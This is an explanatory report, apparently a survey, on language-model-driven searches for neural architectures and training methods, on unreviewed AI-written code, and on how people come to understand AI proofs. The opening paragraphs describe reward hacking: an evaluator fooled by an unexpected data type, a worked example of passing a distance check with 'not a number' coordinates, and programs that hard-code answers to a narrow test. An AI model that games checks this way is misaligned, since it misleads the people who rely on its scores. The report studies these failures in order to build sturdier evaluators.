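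The retest helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If both tests have the same bug, a program that exploits it will pass both. The search can also produce more of these programs over time, because one that scores high enters the archive and later programs are based on it.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a case in which the evaluator mistakenly gave high scores to some candidate programs that returned an unexpected type of data. This happened even though AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator.

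Suppose, for example, that an evaluator gives higher scores to answers with more points but rejects any answer in which two points are less than 1 apart. A program could return points whose coordinates are all "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Every distance between the points would then be "not a number" too. In Python, checking whether such a value is less than 1 gives false, so the evaluator would not reject the answer, however many points it contained.

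An evaluator can also test too little even if it has no bugs. When Real and colleagues scored AutoML-Zero's programs on data from a single small network, the search copied that network's weights into the program as fixed numbers. The program solved that task perfectly but couldn't learn another. When they used many tasks (up to 100), each with different weights, fixed numbers no longer worked, and the search found backpropagation.

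The best protection against false results is a check that cannot be wrong. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half values so that it could test whether the method was exactly right. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, any mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) pair teams of agents with formal verification, in which a computer uses logical proof to check correctness.

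Chen, Wang and Qu rank formal proof checkers as the strongest evaluators and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. Tests of a new training method fall somewhere in between, and they are more reliable when run on networks and data that the search did not use.

### Discoveries that program search is likely to miss

Testing a training method requires training a network with it. If each test took 100 hours of computing, testing 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours, and training a full-size language model takes far more than 100 hours. Searches for better AI therefore have to test most ideas on small networks, and the idea that works best on those may not be the best for large networks.

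Small tests predict the results of large ones with varying accuracy. Using only small sets of items, FunSearch evolved a rule for packing items into bins, and the rule did even better on larger sets. On the smallest sets in a standard benchmark, FunSearch's rule used 5.3 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8 percent for a common rule called best fit. On the largest sets, the figures were 2.5 and 4.9 percent.

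Some of the programs AutoML-Zero found calculated their learning rate with a formula that happened to give a good value on the tasks used in the search but would not on others. The researchers had to find these formulas in the code and replace them by hand before they could tune the programs for new tasks.

A search also needs a score that rewards partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score improves smoothly and sometimes performs poorly when it does not.

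A design that needs several changes at once is especially hard to find. Suppose it needs three changes, and a proposal has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing each. If every change helps on its own, the search needs about 3,000 proposals. If the changes help only when combined, the first or second won't raise the score, so all three must appear in the same proposal, and the search needs about a billion.

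An archive of varied programs reduces this problem because it can keep a program that is not yet among the best. A language model can also make several related changes in one edit, as AlphaEvolve's did when it enlarged the image classifier and replaced its optimizer. But the model needs some basis for combining those changes, which it gets mostly from human code and writing. The objection about imitation is stronger here because the training data affect which large changes a model is likely to try, even though they don't limit what it can write.

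People can also rule out a discovery by the way they set up the search. The number of steps needed to multiply two very large n×n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω, so a lower ω means faster multiplication. For 40 years, every improvement to the best upper bound on ω had relied on the same technique, the *laser method*. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, also used this method and lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Their new optimization program accounted for about 60 percent of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that program accounted for the rest.

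Two months later, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explains that OpenAI started from formulas for multiplying polynomials rather than from the laser method. The search by Dupont and colleagues could not have found this proof, because every candidate was a program for tuning the laser method's parameters.

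Newer systems give the model more freedom. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the procedure that chooses which programs go into each prompt. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets a coding agent run the search, deciding which past attempts to read and what to try next. Other agents can rewrite their own harness. AgentDiscover relies on a separate evaluator to score the results, so a more flexible search still needs a good test.

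## What new AI designs and training methods have these models found?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups used language models to search for better neural networks and better ways to train them. The models found improvements, but most of the published gains are modest, and some of the largest came from methods people already knew. None of the new designs is nearly as important as the transformer.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on the usual 100-point scale, and it took less computing to train. The advantage lasted as developers built larger networks, and within a few years almost everyone who trained language models had switched. Most of its parts already existed. Earlier translation networks used attention but also read the text one word at a time. The transformer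 dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention instead.

A new design can be compared with the transformer by how much it improves on the best existing method, how well it performs in much larger networks, how much it differs from known parts, and how widely other developers adopt it. Its parts need not be new if the way they are combined changes how the whole network works.

### ASI-ARCH and the "AlphaGo moment"

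The boldest claim came in July 2025, from Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to a Go program from Google DeepMind that once played a move, Move 37, which surprised experts and turned out to be excellent. The paper describes ASI-ARCH, a system of agents that ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 architectures that the abstract calls innovative and state-of-the-art. (A later version counts 105.)

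ASI-ARCH's search covered *linear attention*. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that such models still do worse than ordinary transformers, especially at retrieving something from earlier in the text. The search started from DeltaNet, the design that Yang and colleagues had made practical to train.

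In each round, a "researcher" agent took one of the ten best designs so far, looked at four others, proposed a change and wrote the code. An "engineer" agent trained a network of 20 million weights and fixed the code if it crashed. An "analyst" agent then compared the result with earlier experiments and with notes from the research literature. Each design's score was the average of its improvement in prediction error, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design's quality. Promising designs went on to networks of 340 million weights, and the best of those to 1.3 billion.

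Many readers disliked the title and abstract, and some suspected that the designs all performed about equally well and that the winners had been lucky. The suspicion was reasonable for the first stage, where each benchmark had only 500 questions. At an accuracy of about 35 percent, chance alone moves a score on that many questions by about 2 points either way, so the best of 1,773 designs would look good even if none were better than DeltaNet. Retraining the promising designs at a larger size removes many of the lucky winners, but not all.

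"State-of-the-art" was also a weaker claim than it seemed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, describes the architectures only as designs that beat DeltaNet in the second stage. DeltaNet was no longer the best of its family. In ASI-ARCH's own scoring instructions for its judging model, DeltaNet was worth 5 points out of 10 and its published successor, Gated DeltaNet, was worth 10.

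The paper's "scaling law for scientific discovery" is based on a graph in which the number of successful designs rises in a straight line with computing time. But the graph counts designs that beat a fixed standard, so the line would be just as straight if the hundredth design were no better than the first. It does not show that more computing leads to better and better architectures.

The search system discarded any network whose training error was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a bug was letting the network see the tokens it was supposed to predict. This bug is common and the precaution is sensible, but the rule would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size.

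Despite their gains, the five finalists train more slowly than DeltaNet and use more memory. At 1.3 billion weights, they process 3,426 to 4,168 tokens a second in training, compared with 5,063 for DeltaNet, so they need 21 to 48 percent more time to train on the same text. They use 42 to 99 percent more memory. An engineer could instead use the extra time to train DeltaNet for longer, which would also improve it.

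There is better evidence that the search learned something general. Liu, Nan and colleagues had the system summarise its best designs as rules and apply them to three other kinds of efficient network, each with 340 million weights. Average benchmark scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, which people had already refined heavily.

The researchers classified the ideas behind each design as coming from the literature, the system's own earlier experiments, or neither. Only 6.6 percent of the ideas in the best designs came from neither, compared with 10.1 percent for all designs. The best designs mostly combined gates with convolutions, which mix each position with its neighbours. One of them, HybridGateFlow, adds a short convolution, a long convolution and an unchanged copy of the input to DeltaNet's output, and calculates how much weight to give each.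 The researchers could say what every part does and compared the result to mixture of experts, a known technique. Unlike Move 37, the design would not have puzzled a specialist, although nobody has proved why this combination works better than another.

Other researchers have used the designs, but mainly as test material. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, trained 97 of them both as ordinary networks and as *spiking* networks, whose neurons send only ones and zeros. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the designs' advantages depend heavily on the kind of network around them. ASI-ARCH's paper now has a plainer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

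### Context-First DeltaNet

The strongest published discovery so far comes from the same family of networks. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, improved on Gated DeltaNet-2, a much stronger baseline than the one ASI-ARCH used.

To see what the agents changed, it helps to know how the memory works. For each token, the network computes a *key* k, which serves as an address, and a *value* v, which is the content to store. Later tokens send a *query* to read the memory, which is a matrix S. The simplest form of linear attention adds each new value to whatever is already at that address. If the memory holds 5 at some address and the new value is 3, it ends up with 8. DeltaNet first reads what the memory would predict for the key and then stores only the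 error:

S ← S + k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

Here the prediction is 5, the error is −2, and the memory ends up with the correct value, 3. Gated DeltaNet added a control that lets old contents fade. Gated DeltaNet-2 lets different parts of the memory fade at different speeds and has separate controls for erasing and writing. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares all these designs in one notation, which shows that each is a small step from the one before.

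Context-First DeltaNet adds a second memory, a vector m. What the network reads from the matrix depends on the query, but the vector contributes the same thing to every query, so it can hold information that is useful throughout a passage. For each new token, the two memories predict the value together, and the network corrects the vector first. Without the gates and some scaling, the steps are:

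1. error = v − (Sᵀk + c m)
2. m ← m + c × error
3. remaining error = v − (Sᵀk + c m), using the new m
4. S ← S + k (remaining error)ᵀ

The number c determines how much the vector contributes to each prediction. Suppose both memories are empty, c is 0.25 and one entry of the value is 8. The error is 8, so the vector's entry becomes 2. It now adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to every prediction, which leaves 7.5 for the matrix to store.

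The vector changes the correction to the matrix only slightly. Given the design's limits on c and its other learned numbers, the vector can reduce the error passed on to the matrix by at most about 16 percent, and by less than 1 percent at the start of training. But unlike the matrix, the vector does not fade, so small corrections can add up over a long text.

Liu, An and colleagues trained every design with the same amount of computing and rejected any that took more than 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline. The full tests gave these results.

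| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million weights | Context-First, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | Context-First, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (prediction error, lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on the last words of passages | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions, percent correct | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
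| Finding a fact planted in a long text, percent | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real documents, percent | | | 32.52 | 33.41 |

The design therefore kept an advantage after an almost ninefold increase in size, which many ideas from small experiments do not, but most of its gains shrank. The improvement on Wikipedia text fell from 3.1 to 1.9 percent, and the gain in finding planted facts fell from 4 points to 0.4. The gain on common-sense questions grew, but Gated DeltaNet-2 scored unusually badly on them at the larger size. The best of the other baselines, Kimi Delta Attention, scored 53.90, only 0.63 points below the new design. The paper lists a single random seed for training, so nobody yet knows how much retraining the same networks would change these figures.

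The retrieval results also show that an evaluator can overstate what a design can do. To save compute, the search tested whether the network could predict each token of the answer after the first, given the correct tokens before it. On the easiest task, with a text of about 4,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet passed this test 98 percent of the time at 150 million weights. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded 1 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for Gated DeltaNet-2. Across all the planted-fact tasks, the search's test showed a gain of 21 points, while the full test showed a gain of 4. The search therefore chose this design partly for an ability that mostly disappeared under a more realistic test, although it was still the better design overall.

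This design is better explained than most. The paper gives the complete equations and traces each part to a proposal. An agent with a background in linear attention suggested the vector, building on an earlier human design. Another let the network learn the point from which it measures addresses, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, adjusted the size of the corrections to match. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved the prediction of text but lowered common-sense and retrieval scores. A fourth agent took this as a sign that the order was wrong and reversed it. The reasoning is easy to follow and the comparison of the two orders supports it, but there is no proof that correcting the vector first is better in general.

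### How the team of agents worked

All 16 agents used the same model, but each began with a different profile of about 2,000 words on a scientific field, such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or cache design. They kept private notes and could all read a shared record of proposals and results. In each round, one agent proposed a design, two reviewers checked the mathematics and the novelty, and a separate agent wrote the code. The team had 80 rounds and trained 63 designs, using a little under 10²¹ operations in all.

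A formula chose whose turn it was:

average recent reward + 0.25 √(log(all recent turns) / own recent turns)

An agent earned a reward when its design beat the best one so far. The formula's first term favours successful agents, and its second favours those that have had few chances. Older turns count for less, with their weight halving after 32 more rounds.

Liu, An and colleagues repeated the search with one feature removed at a time. On their combined scale, where Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 0, the full team's best design reached 1.04. The best design reached 0.76 when the agents simply took turns, 0.56 when they lost their private notes between rounds, and 0.54 when they had no scientific profiles. The team without profiles found its best design in round 22, while the full team found Context-First DeltaNet in round 68.

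These comparisons suggest that varied starting points help a team of identical models avoid getting stuck on the same ideas. They are weak evidence of the exact size of each effect, because the paper reports only one run of each version and a single run can do well by chance. The full team's best design was better than the best one found when the agents took turns, but a smaller share of the full team's designs improved on the ones they built on (9 of 41, compared with 15 of 46).

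### Smaller searches

Other groups have tried language models on smaller networks and less familiar problems. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a Claude model designed networks for 17 tasks. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that kept a list of hypotheses, each with a confidence score that rose or fell after every experiment. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent worked on one problem for ten weeks.

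| Search | What the agents designed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Networks for 17 tasks, including images, sound and heart recordings | Published networks, some designed by experts for the task | Best on 11 tasks |
| Koo and colleagues | Small image classifiers, without a starting design | The search's own first attempt, and small networks designed by people | 94.11 percent on CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs, up from 18.91 |
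| Safdar and Saadeldin | An image classifier that may not use attention between positions | A weak starting version | Strong for its size on small tests, but below the best on ImageNet |
| Zhao and colleagues | Spiking networks for text | DeltaNet, an ordinary network | A perplexity of 26.4, compared with 27.5 |

The jump in the second row looks large mainly because the first attempt was so poor. Small networks that people designed are a fairer comparison, and the result roughly matches or slightly beats them with fewer weights. NeuroGate, the spiking design in the last row, needs an estimated 31.7 times less energy for its arithmetic than a standard transformer, though this figure comes from counting operations, not from measuring a chip. The search took about 132 GPU-days.

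Jeong and colleagues measured what the language model contributed. The model quickly found a good design for each task and then stopped improving. The researchers then had it divide its design into up to 20 slots, with several possible parts for each, and used an ordinary evolutionary search to try combinations. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the best published network had an error of 48.23 percent. The model's own design reduced this to 45.08 percent, and the evolutionary search reduced it to 38.71 percent. A language model seems to be good at proposing sensible designs and less good at working out how a large number of small choices interact.

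The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's study got stuck in a similar way. It ran about 100 experiments over 2,400 GPU-hours, and one early idea produced about 80 percent of its total gain on CIFAR-10. A long run of failures followed, which ended when the researchers gave the agent access to the literature and let it make larger changes to the code. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of its caution to their rule of keeping a change only if it improved the result immediately. The agent rediscovered several well-known findings and overturned one standard design choice for this unusual kind of network. It had more human guidance than "autonomous" suggests, since the last phase began with a list of five example directions and the agent tried versions of all five.

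A model can also learn from its own designs. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), a coding model with 7 billion weights wrote small image networks over 22 cycles, and the researchers trained it further on the best ones, excluding near-copies. The networks' average accuracy after one pass through the data rose from 28 to 49 percent. Simple hand-made networks reach 35 to 45 percent under the same conditions. The gains stopped after about 18 cycles, and Khalid and colleagues do not claim that the designs would beat human ones after full training.

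### Do agents change how a model learns?

A better training method could help almost every later network, while a better architecture helps one family of networks. The best-known attempt to automate the search for both is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in 2026. It gives an agent a single file of training code in which the agent can change anything, including the architecture and the optimizer. Each experiment takes five minutes and is scored by prediction error on new text.

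Agents that are free to change anything may not use that freedom. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the edits made in autoresearch behaved like a search over settings, and did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two conventional algorithms for tuning settings. The score that agents optimize may also lead them to designs that are worse in other ways. When Liu, An and colleagues had their agents optimize only for prediction error, the best design was much better at predicting the last words of passages but worse at common-sense questions, at finding planted facts and even at predicting Wikipedia text.

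Chi and colleagues built their benchmark to separate new settings from new methods. It contains ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm or a related procedure, such as removing unneeded weights. An agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the code. The benchmark then runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent has never had access to scores the resulting model. A score of 0.1 means the result matches the original code's, and 1 means a perfect result. In a task on averaging networks, for example, the original code reaches 68.6 percent accuracy. The best submission reached 70.1 percent, so it gained 1.5 of the 31.4 points between the original result and a perfect one and scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.5/31.4 = 0.143.

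Six systems, built on models from the GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Kimi K3 families, averaged 0.166, and more than 40% of the attempts scored below the original code. The average somewhat understates how well the agents did, because a perfect result is often impossible. For example, no language model can predict every word of a text with certainty.

Of the agents' 263 submissions, 141 changed only how the training runs, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model being trained learns, for example through a different objective, a new source of feedback or a different rule for updating the weights. These scored 0.226 on average, versus 0.126 for the rest. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns was 8 percent when the agents had the least time to reason and 64 percent when they had the most. Stronger agents also made such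 changes more often, so the difference in scores is probably due partly to the agents themselves.

Changing how a model learns is not the same as inventing a new way to learn. The most successful submissions used methods that people already knew:

- In a board puzzle, the original code used reinforcement learning and solved 17 percent of the boards. Some agents generated many boards, had a program work out the best moves and trained the model to imitate them, which solved all of them. This works only for problems that a program can already solve.
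- In a task on removing weights from a network, one agent added two rounds of training in which the smaller network learned to imitate the original. Perplexity fell from 53.4 to about 13, but the original method had involved no training at all.

An experienced engineer might well have made the same choices, and could explain afterwards why they worked. They are good engineering, and the gain on the board puzzle was very large, but neither is a new training algorithm that would carry over to the next large language model. Lion, which program search found without a language model, is closer to being such an algorithm.

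### What the public record may leave out

All these searches tested their designs on networks of at most a few billion weights. None of the papers reports that a company has used its design in a major model, though there has hardly been time for that with the newest ones. The transformer was also first tested in small models, and nobody could have been sure in 2017 that it would become the standard design for language models.

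Leading laboratories can test ideas on far larger networks, but they have good reason to keep a valuable training method secret, because a competitor could copy it from a few lines of code. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of self-improving AI, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 scored 57.9 percent on an internal index of self-improvement, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as fixing research systems, speeding up kernels, improving training recipes and running experiments. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or the formula that combines them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the score came from a new idea. A laboratory could already have a better design than any described in public, but while it remains secret, outsiders cannot check how large the improvement is, whether it is new or whether anyone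 understands it.

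## Can people follow the code, designs and proofs that AI now produces?

Language models now produce more code and mathematics than people can read closely, and much of it goes unread. When specialists have studied an important result, they have often explained it within days or weeks, though some results still puzzle them. Nobody has shown that any of this work is impossible for humans to understand.

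### Code that nobody reads

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted 196,212 *pull requests*, the sets of changes that developers submit for review before adding them to the shared code. Output per developer reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

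| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share that an automatic reviewer examined | 19 percent | 84 percent |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |

Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests went through without human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the target, and about 99 of those 310 went through without human review, nine times as many. Reviewers also approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, and the records don't show how closely they read them.

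The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But he and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Software can keep working for months while fewer and fewer people understand how it works. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so the shift may be smaller at other companies.

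AI laboratories have published less about their own reviewing. Anthropic and Google report what share of their code AI writes, but those figures do not show how much of that code a person read carefully.

People can have code in front of them without understanding it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from early 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave one group an AI assistant that could write the code. In a quiz straight afterwards, this group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those without the assistant. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who simply took its code.

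People also misread short programs that have nothing to do with AI. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of functions under 15 lines long. They were correct about 40 percent of the time, which fell to 31 percent when a program had replaced the names with meaningless ones and scrambled the order in which the code appeared. Engineers at AI companies are more skilled than most students, but they have to read far more than 15 lines.

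### A program that worked before anyone knew why

Mathematics offers better evidence about unexplained results, because specialists study the important ones closely. A group of mathematicians that included Geordie Williamson used AlphaEvolve to look for large *hypercubes* in a network of orderings. The network has one point for every way to order n objects, and it links two orderings if swapping two objects turns one into the other. A hypercube is a set of 2^d points connected like the corners of a d-dimensional cube.

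In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues scored each program on a related quantity that equals the dimension when the orderings form a hypercube. Their own best construction scored 2n − 4 for even n. AlphaEvolve tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs overnight, for about $70 at public prices, and one scored much higher. Williamson recalls in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that they did not understand why the program performed well, and that they spent several days "decompiling" it into something with human meaning.

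The group began by reading the code, and found that much of it did nothing useful. One optimization routine almost never ran, and a search through many possible constructions always chose the same one. The small part that mattered reversed binary digits. With eight objects, numbered 0 to 7, you write each number with three binary digits and read them backwards. The number 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. Doing this for every number gives the ordering

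0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

If you also change every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0, you get

7, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 0.

These two orderings are opposite corners of a 12-dimensional hypercube. For n = 2^m objects, the same construction gives a hypercube of dimension m × 2^(m−1).

| Objects | Best score from the group's own construction | Dimension from AlphaEvolve's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
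| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The group explained the result within a few days. They had already found the orderings for eight objects by hand, without noticing the pattern. Once they saw it, they proved that it works for every power of 2, although AlphaEvolve had tested programs only on 10 to 50 objects. They also showed that no hypercube can have more than twice as many dimensions.

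FunSearch's cap set of 512 points has been harder to explain. Ellenberg and colleagues write that they still have no satisfying explanation for why it is so large, and that perhaps none exists. The cap set search sought a record for a single size, which might depend on a lucky arrangement with no wider pattern. The other search sought a program that does well for every n from 10 to 50, and such a program needs some general rule, which people can then look for.

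### The Unique Games proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the *Unique Games Conjecture*, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. A unique game is a puzzle in which you give each point of a network one of a fixed set of colours. For each link, the colour you choose at one end leaves only one allowed colour at the other.

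If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily. You pick a colour for one point, follow the links to work out the rest, and try another colour if you reach a contradiction. This method fails if every colouring breaks even a few rules. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard, which means very hard in the worst case, to distinguish a puzzle where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from one where every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

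Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has confirmed the result, so people only have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. This is an extreme case of verifying a result without understanding it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by anyone.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, was one of the first specialists to try. She had worked towards a proof for years, but found the paper so badly written that she needed help from AI to read it. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its main new idea was a recursive code that she called "some alien craziness". But she thought that people could learn a lot from the proof, and suspected that one with a more natural code might exist.

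The proof needs a code to turn a logic puzzle into a unique game. Roughly, the colours represent pieces of an encoded solution. A *noise test* makes small random changes to the encoding and compares the results. Encodings of real solutions should nearly always pass, while anything else should often fail. Many codes meet only one of these requirements well.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), which extracts new techniques from OpenAI's release, reduces the new code to a single lemma. The code uses a map C from longer strings of bits to shorter ones. The short strings also sit inside the space of long ones, and if you shift the input by a short string k, the output shifts by the same amount:

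C(x + k) = C(x) + k

The random changes in the noise test rarely affect C(x), so encodings of real solutions pass. But any sufficiently varied family of linear checks detects such a change at least one time in eight, which makes it hard for false encodings to pass. An existing theorem by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra then applies unchanged. The proof therefore has one very unfamiliar part, while specialists know its other main parts well.

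Minzer was among the first to hear of the proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that friends began sending him rumours on September 11, and that three researchers then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. With so many experts interested, some will probably read the proof soon, but it could still go unexplained.

Most of the release will get less attention. Aaronson puts the total at 372 results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues part of the release, listing 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might have problems.

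Automatic reviewers can help with such a backlog, but they also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held. In another case, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed a repaired proof three times and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it.

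### How people simplify AI proofs

An AI proof of the Komlós conjecture shows how quickly mathematicians can improve an explanation. Suppose you have a collection of vectors, each of length at most 1, and may reverse any of them before adding them up. The conjecture is that you can always keep every coordinate of the total below some fixed number, no matter how many vectors or dimensions there are.

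According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), an AI research agent found the first proof of the conjecture. The proof was technical and relied on heavy machinery. It gave a bound of about 7.5, which a second AI-assisted proof lowered to about 6.9. Mathematicians then found they could drop much of the machinery if they did not care about the exact bound. Afonso Bandeira wrote up a simpler version, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof by another route. Nikhil Bansal explained a third proof, based on an algorithm, and showed how it differed from earlier attempts.

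In another case, people did this work before publication. A *minimum spanning tree* is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a way to find one without random choices, in time proportional to the number of links. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) presented such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

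Their paper therefore gives an explanation that three specialists have already worked through. Other researchers noticed it within days. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which is about finding the shortest routes through a network, cites it the same month and comes with Lean files for its own results.

People could also read an older algorithm for the same problem, finding minimum spanning trees, without fully understanding it. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published it in 2002 and proved that no method based on comparing edge weights could be faster by more than a constant factor. But they could not say how fast it was, because nobody knew how fast the best method could be. The new result implies that their algorithm also takes linear time in this standard version of the problem, a basic fact that people didn't know for 24 years after it was published.

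AI proofs need simplifying partly because of their style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the theorems in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cites. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and were more likely to differ from human proofs on more complex theorems. Anyone with some training can understand Euclid's theorems, however, so an unfamiliar style does not make a proof impossible for people to understand.

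The mathematical cases probably make AI's work look easier to follow than most of it is. Experts will spend weeks studying a proof for its own sake if it solves a famous problem. But there may be nobody who studies a change to training code that lowers prediction error by 1 percent, especially if a better one replaces it the following week. Context-First DeltaNet is well explained partly because its researchers wanted to publish a paper on it.

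### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If an AI system has learned something people do not know, people may be able to learn it from the system. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025). They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

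Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered, and searched for a direction that separated the positions in the two lines. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

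- **Can another network learn it?** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
- **Is it new to people?** They compared the network's internal numbers for AlphaZero's own games with those for human games, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

Four leading grandmasters then solved, without help, a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set. The researchers had not given the concepts names or written explanations, so the players learned from examples alone.

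The study shows at least some knowledge in a superhuman system is teachable. With four players and no comparison group, it cannot show exactly how much of the gain came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues also discarded any concept the weaker network failed to learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they were most likely to find too hard. Choosing the right move is also only part of understanding, because a player may recognise the kind of position in which a quiet move works without being able to say why it works.

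### What makes AI designs easier or harder to follow

When a search selects programs only by their score, nothing keeps the code tidy. In their early experiments with FunSearch, Ellenberg and colleagues asked the model to keep the code short. They left this request out of their AlphaEvolve prompt, and the winning program contained much more code that did nothing. Useless code is easy to delete once you have found it, but the search may also accumulate many small adjustments that each help a little, and deleting those would lower the score.

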